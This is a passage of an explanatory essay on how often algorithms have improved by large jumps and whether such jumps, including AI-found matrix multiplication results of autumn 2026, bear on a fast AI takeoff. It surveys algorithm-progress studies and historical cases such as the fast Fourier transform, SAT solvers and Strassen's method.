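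A reduction between two problems often fails to turn a good approximate solution to one into a good approximate solution to the other. In a network of 1,000 computers, one task might be to choose the fewest computers that together touch every link, and another to choose the most computers with no link between any two. Solving either task exactly also solves the other, because the computers left out of a best solution to one form a best solution to the other. But if the best answers are 490 and 510 computers, a method that guarantees at most twice the minimum for the first task might choose 980. That leaves only 20 for the second task, about a twenty-fifth of the best possible. Two problems can therefore differ greatly in how well people can solve them in practice, even when a fast exact algorithm for one would give a fast exact algorithm for the other. This is one reason that computational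 hardness does not by itself rule out a fast takeoff.

### Patterns that recur in practice

Programs can also resemble each other in how they calculate and move data, even when neither problem reduces to the other. In 2006, computer scientists at the University of California, Berkeley, published a list of thirteen such patterns, which they called "dwarfs". The list extended seven that Phillip Colella had identified in scientific computing. The thirteen include calculations with dense matrices (those with few zeros), calculations with sparse ones, simulations on grids, Fourier transforms and searches through networks. The group wanted to help engineers design parallel computers that would suit many programs.

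A better chip or software library for one pattern can help much of science, but a better algorithm may not apply as widely. For example, programmers solve both knapsack and edit distance with dynamic programming, the one of the thirteen patterns in which a program fills in a table of answers to smaller versions of the problem. The October results improved the growth rate for knapsack but not for edit distance.

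Sharing works much better for neural networks, because most of the arithmetic in training them is dense matrix multiplication, whether they process text, images or speech. A layer that connects 10,000 inputs to 10,000 outputs needs 100 million multiplications for each item it processes, while applying a simple function to each output takes only about 10,000 operations. Developers also use the same few library routines for matrix multiplication, so a faster routine can speed up all their models without any time-consuming translation. Matrix multiplication's share of the arithmetic overstates the possible gain, though, because chips also spend time moving data.

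## How often algorithms have improved by large jumps

Estimating how often algorithms improve by large jumps requires drawing up a list of problems first and then looking up the history of every one, including those with no large jump. A single example, such as a routine that became nine million times faster, does not show how common such jumps are.

Sherry and Thompson did this for 113 problems in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (2021). They were responding to broad claims based on very few cases. In 2010, for example, advisers to the US president wrote that in many areas better algorithms had improved performance far more than faster processors had, but their evidence came from one kind of software, linear solvers.

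### How the survey worked

Sherry and Thompson used the course syllabi of 20 leading computer science departments to pick 11 areas that many of the departments taught, such as databases, cryptography and robotics. They chose one textbook per area for each decade since the 1960s, but some areas had none in the early decades, so the total was 57. They then listed the problems that these books treated as important and that at least one research paper addressed directly. Finally, they went through more than 1,137 papers to find when each problem got its first algorithm and when someone found a better one.

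They counted an algorithm as an improvement only if it lowered the worst-case growth rate, which is how fast the number of steps on the hardest input rises with input size. They excluded algorithms that give approximate answers, run on quantum computers, or only spread the same work over more processors.

To compare problems, they divided the steps of the old algorithm by the steps of the new one at a fixed input size and turned the ratio into a yearly average over t years:

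yearly improvement = (old steps / new steps)^(1/t) − 1

One problem on the list is to find the stretch of adjacent numbers with the largest sum in a sequence of n numbers. The first algorithm, from 1977, took n³ steps. Within two years there were algorithms that took n² and then n log n steps, and in 1982 Kadane found one that takes n. For a million numbers, going from n³ to n cuts the number of steps by a factor of a trillion. Spread over the 42 years from 1977 to 2019, that is an average improvement of 93% a year. But all of it came in the first five years, and the number of steps can't grow more slowly than n, because any method has to read all n numbers.

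### What they found

The average problem had eight published algorithms, but only 1.44 of those after the first improved the growth rate. This fits the guess by the commenter in Christiano's discussion that most problems would see one or two big jumps at most. If anything, the number of big jumps is lower than 1.44, because a change from n^2.9 to n^2.8 also counts as an improvement, even though it saves only a factor of four at a million items.

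Progress was extremely uneven. Just under half of the problems showed little or no improvement, even for large inputs. At the other extreme, 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year on average. For most of these, the first algorithm took exponential time and a later one took polynomial time.

| Input size | Median improvement per year | Problems that improved faster than hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 6% | 18% |
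| 1 million | 15% | 30% |
| 1 billion | 28% | 43% |

The hardware comparison uses processor speeds from 1978 to 2017, as measured by a standard test. An improvement of 15% a year doubles speed about every five years. Algorithms for the median problem would have improved as fast as hardware only at an input size of about a trillion.

Progress is uneven, which these medians don't show. Sherry and Thompson contrast the "large, but infrequent" improvements of algorithms with the smooth improvement of hardware. A problem can pass through only a few growth rates on the way from n³ to n, and reaching a better one usually takes a new idea. Once an algorithm reaches the theoretical limit, its growth rate can't improve any further.

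The survey also makes progress look more abrupt than it was, because it counts only changes in an algorithm's growth rate. If programmers made a quadratic algorithm 20% faster every year for ten years, users would have a program six times as fast, but the survey would record no progress because the growth rate would still be n². Ordinary tuning may therefore have sped up programs a lot during periods when the survey shows no change.

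Leaving out constant factors could have distorted the results in the other direction, if algorithms with better growth rates tended to need many more steps per item. Sherry and Thompson checked this by counting the steps of the first and last algorithms for 65% of the problems. Including the constants made almost no difference. They warn that constants may matter more for the remaining problems, since complicated algorithms have steps that are harder to count and are more likely to have large constants. Fast matrix multiplication is the best-known example of an algorithm with large constants.

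### How much room is left

Improvements have become rarer. In the 1970s researchers found a better growth rate for about a third of the problems then known, but in the 2010s they did so for only 7%. One possible explanation is that many problems already have algorithms with the best possible growth rate. To test this, Liu (2021), in *A Metastudy of Algorithm Lower Bounds*, collected lower bounds for the same 113 problems. A lower bound is a proof that no algorithm for a problem can do better than a certain growth rate.

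One of her examples is choosing the order in which to multiply a chain of matrices. The order can greatly change the number of multiplications needed, though not the result. For three matrices of 6 by 5, 5 by 8 and 8 by 4, starting with the first pair takes 432 multiplications and starting with the second pair takes 280. Checking every possible order takes exponential time. In 1973 Godbole published a method that takes n³ steps, and in the early 1980s Hu and Shing reduced this to n log n. In the 1990s other researchers proved that n log n is the limit, so no further jump is possible for this problem.

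Liu classed 64% of the problems as optimal in this sense. For a further 15%, the gap between the best algorithm and the lower bound was smaller than a factor of n. About 15% of her lower bounds depend on unproved conjectures, mostly the assumption that NP-complete problems have no polynomial-time algorithm. For about half of the problems, there is an unconditional proof that no better growth rate exists. Li and colleagues also put the share at around half when they describe this line of work.

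The largest jumps seem to have the fewest opportunities left. If the conjectures hold, only four of the 113 problems could still go from exponential to polynomial time. Factoring large integers, on which much of cryptography relies, was one of the four. The share of problems that improved enormously in the past, 14%, is therefore a poor guide to how many well-known problems will do so in future.

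### Memory and approximate answers

A faster algorithm is of little use if it needs more memory than the computer has. One that stores n² numbers fills 32 gigabytes when n is 64,000. In *How fast are algorithms reducing the demands on memory?*, Rome, Lynch and colleagues (2025) extended the list to 118 problems and worked out the memory use of more than 800 algorithms, most of which had been published without that figure. Nearly 80% of the problems had seen no improvement in how memory use grows with input size. Many had little room to improve, because for 84% of them the best algorithm already used working memory that grew no faster than the input.

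For 17% of the problems, no single algorithm was best in both time and memory, and this share has been growing. A jump in speed on such a problem may require more memory, so it may not meet the condition that developers can exploit a discovery on machines they already own.

Li and colleagues found that accepting approximate answers, which neural networks also give, produced a much better growth rate for only a fifth of the 118 problems. They also calculated the speedups at three input sizes, from a thousand to a billion, and at several levels of tolerated error. In each case, 85 to 90% of the problems showed no noticeable speedup over the best exact algorithm. Several others gained more than 1,000% a year, and very few fell in between.

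Part of the reason is that approximation makes no sense for many problems, such as those with a yes-or-no answer. Other problems may have attracted too little interest. But unlike work on exact algorithms, work on approximation has not slowed. In every decade since the 1970s, researchers have found significant improvements of this kind for 8 to 12% of the problems.

### From a yearly rate to the chance of a jump

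Sherry and Thompson also calculated how often problems moved from one growth rate to another. For each year from 1940 to 2019, they divided the number of problems that made a given move by the number that could have made it, then averaged over the years. A problem whose best algorithm took n² steps had a 0.5% chance per year of getting one that takes n. The chance of a move from n³ to n² was 1.55% per year.

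If p is the yearly chance for one problem, the chance that at least one of m independent problems makes the move within t years is:

1 − (1 − p)^(m × t)

| Yearly chance | One problem, 10 years | One problem, 50 years | At least one of ten problems, 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| 0.5% (n² to n) | 5% | 22% | 39% |
| 1.55% (n³ to n²) | 14% | 54% | 79% |

The first row only illustrates what the chance might be if the slowdown since the 1970s affected these moves too. The middle row is also less exact than it looks. Sherry and Thompson's earlier draft, *Measuring the Pace of Innovation*, covered 128 problems and gave 0.41% for the same move, which would lower the 39% to 34%. On the other hand, the 0.5% excludes moves from n² to n log n, which are almost as valuable as moves from n² to n.

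Both sides of the takeoff debate can cite this evidence. A large jump on a particular problem within a decade is unlikely. But if AI research depends on ten such problems, a large jump on at least one of them in that time is quite likely, and over fifty years the probability rises to 92%.

For the commenter's scenario, though, the figure for a single problem is usually more relevant, because the scenario requires a late jump on the one decisive step. By Amdahl's law, a jump on one of ten equally slow steps speeds up the whole by only about 11%. If the decisive period lasts two years, the chance of a jump from n² to n on the decisive step is about 1%.

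The ten problems may also not be independent. If reductions link them into a cluster, the chance of any large jump in ten years drops from 39% to about 5%, but a jump would have a much greater effect.

An average also hides differences between problems. Suppose half of the quadratic problems are already at their limit and the other half each have a 1% chance of a jump per year. The average is still 0.5% per year, but a problem known to have room for improvement has a nearly 10% chance of a jump within ten years.

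### What the surveys leave out

Textbook problems are an unusual sample. Textbook writers favor problems with clever solutions, which makes jumps look more common than they are. They also favor problems that many people have studied, where the easy gains are mostly gone, which makes future jumps look rarer than they may be elsewhere. Wentworth's speedups of ordinary library code suggest that easy gains remain in the many neglected problems, but nobody has surveyed those in a comparable way.

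Which group the decisive sub-problem belongs to matters a great deal for takeoff. If thousands of well-paid researchers are already trying to speed it up, the textbook problems are probably the better comparison. The surveys offer little guidance on a task that nobody has yet recognized as a separate problem.

A more technical difficulty is that jumps are often measured from a very slow first algorithm. At least 31% of the problems started with an algorithm that takes exponential time, and the first algorithm was often brute force (trying every possibility). To find the best order for multiplying a chain of 20 matrices, brute force checks about 1.8 billion orders, while a better algorithm takes roughly n³, or 8,000, steps. But nobody had been running brute force on long chains, so the better algorithm made a new calculation possible rather than speeding up an existing one. Some of the 14%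 are probably jumps of this kind, from a method that existed mainly as a starting point for theorists.

Finding the best search tree for a set of records is a similar case. Sherry and Thompson list the obvious method as taking exponential time, but in 1971 Knuth published a polynomial algorithm, and Hu and Tucker published one that takes n log n steps. Anyone who first met the problem after 1971 already had these algorithms and so never experienced a jump.

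Worst-case measures can exaggerate progress as well. The simplex method, a standard way to find the best plan under a set of linear constraints, takes exponential time on some specially constructed inputs but is usually fast on real ones. The first polynomial-time algorithm for the problem was a huge advance by the worst-case measure, yet it was slower than the simplex method in practice. Worst-case measures can also miss progress if a new method helps with typical inputs but not with the hardest ones. Measured running times are needed to tell whether solvers and game-playing programs got faster in actual use.

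The surveys cover only problems with an exact definition of a correct answer, which is perhaps their most serious gap for the present question. Rome and colleagues exclude, for example, generating an image that appears to have a certain texture, because there is no agreed test of success. Learning to write, reason or do research is much more like generating a texture than like sorting a list. The surveys therefore leave out the task of making an AI system intelligent, though they may cover many of the routines inside it.

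### The AI-found results of autumn 2026

The historical rates above all reflect work by human researchers. The surveys were finished before AI systems produced their results in autumn 2026, and those results change several entries.

| Entry | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All-pairs shortest paths | n³ | n^2.9995 |
| Matrix multiplication (n by n), and with it linear equations and LU decomposition | about n^2.37 | n^2.25, with proof that this is the limit |
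| Multiplication of n-digit integers | n log n | slightly below n log n |
| Fourier transform | n log n | about n times the square root of log n |
| Coloring a network with three colors | exponential | slightly below exponential |
| Sequence alignment (edit distance) | n², optimal under the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis | n², without that argument for optimality |

The entry on three colors follows from the new 3-SAT algorithms, because a network of n points translates into a formula with only 3n variables. The Fourier transform is on the research group's own list, Algorithm Wiki's *Algorithm Families*, though not among Liu's lower bounds. Its new number of steps holds for a standard theoretical model in which each step forms a weighted sum of two values, as Maier (2026) explains in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*. Liu's lower bound for maximum flow, the problem of sending as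 much as possible through a network of pipes, also relied on the hypothesis that the October algorithms refuted.

Experts have both underestimated and overestimated how much algorithms could still improve. Harvey (2026) writes in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm* that the old bound for integer multiplication was "widely believed to be optimal", but that belief was wrong. For matrix multiplication, many researchers expected an exponent of 2, which turned out to be impossible. A belief that a problem is close to its limit is therefore much weaker evidence than a proof. About half of the textbook problems have such a proof, so no AI system can improve the growth rate of exact worst-case algorithms for them.

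At least seven entries got a better growth rate within about two months, counting linear equations and LU decomposition separately. The 7% figure for the whole of the 2010s corresponds to about eight entries. If AI continues at anything like this pace, the historical rates are far too low to predict future improvements. For example, if the yearly chance of a move from n² to n rose tenfold, to 5%, a single problem would have a 40% chance of such a jump within ten years.

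So far, however, the improvements have become more numerous but not larger. None of the seven took a problem from n² to n or from exponential to polynomial time. For the polynomial entries, the gain at an input size of a billion is less than a factor of six, even ignoring constant factors. Most of the new algorithms are "galactic", the term *What AI math is like* (vitalik.eth.limo, 2026) uses for algorithms whose constant factors are too large for them to be useful at any practical input size.

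## Whether past jumps changed anything quickly in practice

Most of the algorithms found in autumn 2026 are too new or too impractical to show what a large jump does outside mathematics, so older discoveries are more informative. In the 2018 exchange with Christiano, the commenter proposed two tests for a historical precedent.

To pass the strong test, a discovery must improve the growth rate on typical inputs and also give a speedup of about 100-fold on the inputs people were already working with. Strassen's 1969 method for multiplying matrices fails this test because its speedup over the schoolbook method is only about fourfold for thousand-by-thousand matrices, even ignoring constant factors.

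A single discovery passes the weak test if it made a whole field viable. Only a tiny community cares about the problem before such a discovery, and the field has practical uses afterwards.

### The fast Fourier transform

A Fourier transform rewrites a signal, such as a sound recording, as a sum of waves of different frequencies. Calculating it directly from N measurements takes about N² operations. The fast Fourier transform separates the measurements in even positions from those in odd positions, transforms each half by splitting it again in the same way, and combines the results in about N operations. For 1,024 measurements, this takes ten rounds of about 1,024 operations, or roughly 10,000 operations instead of a million.

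James Cooley of IBM and the statistician John Tukey published the fast Fourier transform in 1965. Cooley (1987), in *The Re-Discovery of the Fast Fourier Transform Algorithm*, describes a record of about a thousand measurements as modest, and at that size the method is about 100 times faster than the direct method. A colleague tried it on 2,048 measurements of an earthquake and got the promised speedup, about 190 times at that size. The 1965 paper, *Machine Calculation of Complex Fourier Series*, reports a time of 0.02 minutes for 2,048 points on an IBM 7094. At that rate, a thousand such recordings would take 20 minutes, compared with about 60 hours by the direct method.

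The practical gain was somewhat smaller than these ratios, because people had learned to avoid large transforms. In 1953, for example, Cooley programmed a method of Tukey's for estimating the frequencies in a signal without a large transform.

Gauss had worked out the essentials of the algorithm in the early nineteenth century, long before 1965, and several people later rediscovered parts of it. In 1942 Danielson and Lanczos reported that a calculation by hand took 10 minutes for 8 coefficients and 140 minutes for 64. A quadratic method would have taken 640 minutes for 64 coefficients. They saw little reason to push the idea further, remarking, "If desired, this reduction process can be applied twice or three times."

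By 1965 there were many electronic computers, and new converters could turn a varying voltage into several hundred thousand measurements per second. Rockmore (1999), in *The FFT*, thinks this timing helped the fast Fourier transform spread quickly. The physicist Richard Garwin also promoted it persistently because he wanted to detect Soviet nuclear tests from seismic recordings. Cooley did not see its significance at first and put his own research ahead of programming it. But in 1967 and 1968, workshops on the method attracted heart surgeons, geologists and oceanographers.

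The algorithm existed before the machines that could put it to wide use, which is the reverse of a hardware overhang. It looked like a sudden jump to researchers in 1965, although historians can trace its discovery to more than a century earlier.

### Linear and mixed-integer programming

Linear programming finds the best plan under a set of linear constraints. One example is finding the cheapest diet that supplies enough of each nutrient. Economists treated it mainly as a way of thinking about such choices until George Dantzig proposed the simplex method in 1947. Bixby (2012), in *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation*, reports that the first substantial calculation, a diet problem with 77 variables, took 120 person-days by hand. A similar problem took eight hours on a primitive calculating machine in 1953. Bixby (2015), in *Computational Progress in Linear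 and Mixed Integer Programming*, writes that linear programming became commercially viable in 1960, when oil companies were the main users.

Between 1988 and 2004, better algorithms made one leading solver, CPLEX, about 3,300 times faster, and faster machines contributed a further factor of about 1,600. By the mid-1980s, many people had thought the simplex method would not improve much more. In 1984, Narendra Karmarkar started a burst of research with a new method that ran in polynomial time and was also practical. AT&T's attempt to sell software based on it largely failed, but researchers developed the idea into the barrier methods that solvers still use, and the competition revived work on the simplex method. The 3,300-fold speedup therefore came from several improvements over sixteen years, and it averages about 66% a year.

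Mixed-integer programming is much harder because some quantities must be whole numbers, such as the number of factories a company opens. In 2007 Bixby ran twelve versions of CPLEX, the earliest from 1991, on 1,892 real problems using identical machines. He measured the average speedup of each version over the one before it and multiplied these together to get a total speedup of more than 29,000-fold.

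The eleven steps averaged about 2.5-fold, but the largest, in 1998, made the new version more than ten times faster than its predecessor. Researchers had published useful ideas for about thirty years, commercial software had used almost none of them, and the developers of CPLEX decided to put in as many as they could. The new version contained no great discovery of its own. Bixby writes that users could then, arguably for the first time, solve a large share of difficult real problems with the standard settings. He believes the top researchers would have called this impossible beforehand.

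That step falls well short of 100 and accounts for a little over a fifth of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. But it shows that progress can be abrupt without anyone discovering a missing algorithm. It resembles the AI progress Patel expects, in which researchers combine many existing ideas.

### Satisfiability solvers

Engineers use satisfiability (SAT) solvers for tasks such as checking chip designs. A typical solver of the early 1990s guessed the value of one true-or-false variable, worked out the consequences, and went back to try the other value if it reached a contradiction. It could run into the same contradiction thousands of times in different parts of the search.

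Clause learning, which the solver Grasp used in 1996, avoids much of this repetition. After each contradiction, the solver identifies which guesses caused it and adds a condition that forbids that combination. If three guesses out of fifty caused the contradiction, the solver never has to try those three together again, whatever values it gives the other 47.

*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) reprints a comparison by João Marques-Silva, one of Grasp's developers. Grasp was about 60 and 15,000 times faster than a 1994 solver on the two problems that the older solver could finish. It took 4 and 35 seconds to solve two others that the older solver had not finished in half an hour. Neither solver finished the other five problems. However, Marques-Silva chose the problems to show progress, and it is unclear which hardware he used.

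*A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, 2020) measured what happened after this jump by running old and new solvers on a computer from 1999 and one from 2019. Each solver had 15 minutes for each of 200 problems.

| Solver | Problems solved on the 1999 computer | Problems solved on the 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp (1996) | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff (2001) | 48 | 71 |
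| Siege (2003) | 37 | 93 |
| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL (2019) | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat (2019) | 77 | 195 |

Twenty years of hardware progress let Grasp solve only three more problems but let MapleSat solve 118 more. Glucose, a newer solver, solved more problems on the old computer than any of the old solvers did on the new one. All three old solvers already used clause learning, so these differences come from the many smaller improvements that followed. The problems date from competitions in 2009 and 2012, which may favor newer solvers.

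Practical use began to grow rapidly within about five years of Grasp. *The Silent (R)evolution of SAT* (Hecher, Fichte and colleagues, 2023) dates the breakthrough to around the millennium and reports that the technology is now used in all areas of innovation. It is harder to establish whether clause learning improved the typical rate at which solving time grows with formula size, because two formulas of the same size can differ enormously in difficulty.

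### Multigrid methods, public-key cryptography and MP3

Engineers who simulate heat or air flow often divide space into a grid and repeatedly adjust the value at each point to fit its neighbors. This soon smooths out differences between nearby points, but a correction needs many rounds to cross a large grid. Multigrid methods also solve the problem on coarser grids, where a correction has fewer points to cross, and use the result to improve the solution on the fine grid. Soviet mathematicians described the idea in the 1960s, and Achi Brandt showed in the 1970s how efficient it could be.

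For a standard test equation on N grid points, the best simple adjustment methods take about N^1.5 steps and multigrid takes about N. The difference is a factor of 64 on a 64-by-64 grid and 1,000 on a 1,000-by-1,000 grid, before counting the extra work that multigrid does at each point. The gain at the grid sizes common in the 1970s was therefore probably below 100, and it grew as computers became able to handle larger grids. Cooley recalls that Roger Hockney had already solved a similar equation in 1965 with another fast method, a form of the fast Fourier transform that takes about N log N steps on simple regions.

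Some physics simulations seem to have gained far more. According to a 2004 report that Grace quotes, better algorithms made simulations of certain models of magnetism ten million times faster between 1970 and 1995, while hardware made them a thousand times faster. But the report argued for more spending on such simulations, so its examples are probably unusually favorable.

Public-key cryptography solved a problem that previously had no good solution. Before 1976, two people who wanted to exchange secret messages had to agree on a key in advance, perhaps by sending a courier. A thousand people who all wanted to message each other privately needed 499,500 keys. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a way around this in 1976, and the RSA system followed a year later. Each person publishes one key for encrypting messages and keeps another for decrypting them, so a thousand people need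 only a thousand pairs of keys.

British government mathematicians found the main ideas of public-key cryptography a few years before others published them, but kept them secret. The largest economic effect came nearly twenty years after publication. In the mid-1990s, once enough people were online to make internet shopping worthwhile, web browsers began using public-key cryptography to protect card payments.

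The MP3 format, which dates from the early 1990s, made music files much smaller by discarding detail that listeners can hardly hear. Rockmore notes that its encoding relies on a close relative of the Fourier transform. A four-minute song takes up about 42 megabytes on a CD but only about 4 as an MP3 of common quality. Over a fast telephone modem of the late 1990s, the song would have taken about 100 minutes to download uncompressed and about 9 minutes as an MP3.

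An elevenfold reduction is modest compared with the others in this section, and it took years of engineering on several related formats. Yet it made songs small enough to share online, and by 1999, roughly seven years after the format became a standard, millions of people were doing so. The commenter also considered MP3 mainly an engineering advance, made possible by ordinary computers that were already fast enough to play the files.

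### Smooth progress in six domains

The cases so far are famous because they worked, so they may not be typical. To find out how algorithms usually improve, Grace collected data on six areas for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that studies risks from advanced AI. The areas were SAT solving, game playing, factoring large numbers, physics simulations, operations research (which includes linear programming) and machine learning. She used competitions, rating lists and published records, and tried to separate the effect of better algorithms from that of faster hardware.

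In most of these areas, algorithms contributed 50 to 100% as much as hardware. Chess programs gained about 50 points a year on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against each other, and roughly half of that gain came from hardware. Go programs improved by about one handicap stone a year. Progress was usually fairly smooth over several years, though not in every year.

Grace calls the survey a collection of first glances, and its data are more reliable in some areas than in others. Competitions whose organizers choose the problems in advance give less biased results than examples chosen afterwards. In SAT competitions, solvers improved by only 5 to 15% a year, depending on the type of problem, much more slowly than in Marques-Silva's examples. However, the competition data begin in 2007, after the jump from clause learning.

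Sharp jumps on single problems can still produce a smooth average. Grace compared the best solving times for 189 practical or handmade SAT problems in competitions two years apart. Some times hardly changed, others fell almost to zero, and the rest were spread fairly evenly in between. On average, the problems took 35% less time. The average would show steady progress, but someone who needed to solve one particular problem might have seen a dramatic speedup or none.

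Progress in a field can look gradual even when every improvement in it is a hundredfold jump. Suppose a field has 100 independent problems, and each has a 5% chance per year of becoming 100 times faster. About five problems jump in a typical year, which raises the geometric average speed by 26%. In most years, three to seven problems jump and the average rises by 15 to 38%.

The choice of measure can also hide jumps. Chess programmers estimated that doubling a computer's speed adds about 60 Elo points. An algorithm that searched 100 times faster would therefore add about 400 points, or eight years of progress at the usual rate. Grace found one conspicuous jump in chess, when the program Rybka 3 appeared in 2008, but it was worth at most about 250 points.

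Smooth progress curves for whole fields are good evidence against a fast takeoff only if AI progress depends on many separate parts, whose jumps average out. If a single sub-problem holds back the whole, its jumps don't average out, and the relevant evidence is the history of individual problems.

### Jumps outside computing

Grace later led a broader search for abrupt progress, AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group expanded until 2020. She and her colleagues examined 38 trends in areas such as ship size, explosives and transatlantic travel, and measured each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. For example, if a record rises by two units a year and stands at 600, and someone reaches 800 five years later, that is 100 years of progress in five years, so the jump is 95 years.

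They found 88 jumps equivalent to more than ten years of progress, including 39 equivalent to at least a hundred. Many of these depended on sparse data or a doubtful choice of trend line. Only ten events produced a jump of at least a hundred years that was also a clear break with the past. Nuclear weapons, for instance, represented about 7,000 years of progress in energy released per weight of explosive.

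AI Impacts looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so it treats its results as a loose upper bound on how often jumps occur in technology generally. Even among these trends, only about a third had a large, clear jump.

The two trends closest to AI were the rating of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018 and the error rate in an image recognition contest, which the neural network AlexNet won in 2012. Neither had a jump equal to more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of such networks, wrote that the field was stunned to see an error rate of 15% when everyone else got 25%. AI Impacts had only two years of earlier results to compare with AlexNet's, so the contest is weak evidence of smooth progress.

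Jumps were also rarer in measures closer to what people ultimately want. They occurred in 13 of 16 trends that measured a single feature of a product, such as the height of a building, but in only two of six that measured how well a product did its job. Even nuclear weapons did not clearly make explosives more cost-effective at first. These are few trends, but they suggest that a jump in the speed of one algorithm need not make AI suddenly more useful.

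A tall building needs steel and money, while an algorithm can spread as fast as people can copy it. Building heights sometimes jumped simply because someone decided to spend far more, as with the Eiffel Tower. The LessWrong post *observed patterns around major technological advancements* considers whether AI will resemble large ships and buildings, which are mostly scaled-up versions of earlier ones, or lasers and nuclear weapons, which work on a new principle. An algorithmic jump belongs in the second group. The investigation shows that such breaks happen, but it covers almost no algorithms, so it provides little evidence of how often such breaks happen in computing.

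### How the cases fare on the two tests

| Discovery | Gain at sizes common at the time | Strong test | Weak test | Time until wide effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplex method, 1947 | No practical method to compare with | Does not apply | Passes | About 13 years |
| Fast Fourier transform, 1965 | 100 to 200 | Passes | Passes | About 3 years in science |
| Multigrid methods, 1960s and 1970s | Probably below 100 | Probably fails | Fails | More than 10 years |
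| Public-key cryptography, 1976 | New ability | Does not apply | Passes | Nearly 20 years |
| MP3, early 1990s | 11-fold smaller files | Fails | Passes | About 7 years |
| Clause learning, 1996 | 60 to 15,000 on selected problems | Probably passes | Passes for industrial use | About 5 years |
| CPLEX version of 1998 | More than 10 | Fails | Passes in part | Available with the upgrade |

The fast Fourier transform is the clearest example of what Christiano asked for, a jump with significant economic impact. Digital audio, medical imaging, radar and communications all use it. It is a weaker precedent because the essential idea was over a century old, though that made no difference to the engineers who suddenly had a method 100 times faster. Clause learning is probably a second example, if its speedups on selected problems were anywhere near typical.

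By Christiano's own standard, even one such example should count somewhat in favor of a fast takeoff. But one example does not show that such jumps are common, because these seven cases were chosen for looking promising and only one passes the strong test without serious doubt. None of the seven suddenly changed the economy as a whole.

The delays in the table may be a poor guide to how quickly an AI developer would benefit. Public-key cryptography had to wait for online shopping, and the Fourier transform had to wait for computers and converters. A developer that already runs a slow step thousands of times a day only needs to replace it, just as CPLEX's customers could get a tenfold speedup by installing the 1998 version. The delays are more relevant to how long the rest of the economy would take to change.

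## Matrix multiplication and the Fourier transform after the AI-found results of 2026

Matrix multiplication takes up most of the arithmetic in training a neural network, and in autumn 2026 an AI model found algorithms for it whose operation count grows much more slowly with matrix size than before. This discovery comes closer to the commenter's scenario than any earlier one, because AI improved a sub-problem that AI training depends on. But the new algorithms can't make training faster in their present form. The easiest way to see why is to look at the first fast method, from 1969.

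### Seven multiplications instead of eight

Let one matrix have the rows (a, b) and (c, d), and another the rows (e, f) and (g, h). The schoolbook method finds the four entries of their product, ae + bg, af + bh, ce + dg and cf + dh, with eight multiplications. According to Quanta Magazine (2021), Volker Strassen reportedly set out to prove that eight was the minimum, and then found a way to do it with seven:

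- M1 = (a + d)(e + h)
- M2 = (c + d)e
- M3 = a(f − h)
- M4 = d(g − e)
- M5 = (a + b)h
- M6 = (c − a)(e + f)
- M7 = (b − d)(g + h)

The entry af + bh equals M3 + M5, because the two ah terms cancel. The other entries are M1 + M4 − M5 + M7, M2 + M4, and M1 − M2 + M3 + M6. The saving comes from using five of the seven products in two entries each.

The saving of one multiplication in eight compounds, because the letters in the formulas can also stand for blocks of numbers. To multiply two matrices with 1,024 rows, a program cuts each into four quarters and applies the formulas to the quarters. This works because the formulas never swap the order of two factors, and order matters when multiplying matrices. Each of the seven products is a smaller matrix multiplication, so the program can apply the formulas again. After ten halvings it reaches single numbers and has done 7^10 (about 282 million)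 multiplications instead of 8^10 (about 1.07 billion). For n rows the count is n^(log₂ 7), or about n^2.807.

A method that multiplies v-by-v matrices with r multiplications, without changing the order of factors, gives the exponent log r / log v. The exponent of matrix multiplication is the lowest exponent that any method can reach or come arbitrarily close to.

Strassen's formulas also contain 18 additions and subtractions of blocks, which don't affect the exponent but do affect the matrix size at which the method starts to save operations. A program that applies the formulas recursively down to single numbers needs fewer operations than the schoolbook method only above about 650 rows. If it applies the formulas just once and multiplies the resulting blocks by the schoolbook method, the threshold is about 16 rows.

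### The exponent from 3 to 9/4

After Strassen, researchers looked for algorithms that compute several matrix products together, in some cases with a small error that they could remove afterwards. The exponent fell quickly until 1987 and then hardly moved. In Quanta Magazine (2024), the computer scientist François Le Gall calls the improvements since then "small and … extremely difficult to obtain".

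| Date | Source of the bound | Exponent | Fewer steps than n³ at n = 10,000, ignoring constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1969 | Strassen | 2.807 | 6-fold |
| 1987 | Coppersmith and Winograd | 2.3755 | 315-fold |
| Mid-2026 | Dupont and colleagues, using AlphaEvolve | 2.3712 | 328-fold |
| September 24, 2026 | OpenAI | 2.258 | 930-fold |
| October 2, 2026 | OpenAI | 2.25 | 1,000-fold |

Work between 1987 and mid-2026 reduced the number of steps at this size by about 4%. Two OpenAI results, eight days apart, then reduced it by a factor of three.

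The model behind these results began training on August 28, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, five weeks before the proof of 9/4. The proof probably took little computing power. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most of the October results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *矩阵乘法难题被AI破解？* (2026), puts the average for a published result at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking. That average leaves out failures. OpenAI posed about 4,000 questions and published 375 series of manuscripts, so if each series answered one question, roughly one attempt in eleven succeeded.

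### How to build an algorithm with this exponent

OpenAI's October proof showed that matrix multiplication algorithms with exponents arbitrarily close to 9/4 exist, but it did not construct one. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a survey of the October release, notes that the argument gives "no competitive finite matrix size". People published explicit constructions within four weeks. Shpilka's *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (2026) gave an explicit algorithm on October 27. Pass's *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) followed three days later with a construction that ends in a Strassen-style recipe.

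Pass starts from polynomials, such as 3 + 2z + 5z², because their products take few multiplications to compute. Two polynomials with L coefficients each have L² pairs of coefficients, but 2L − 1 multiplications are enough, because the product's values at 2L − 1 points determine it. The construction then goes roughly as follows.

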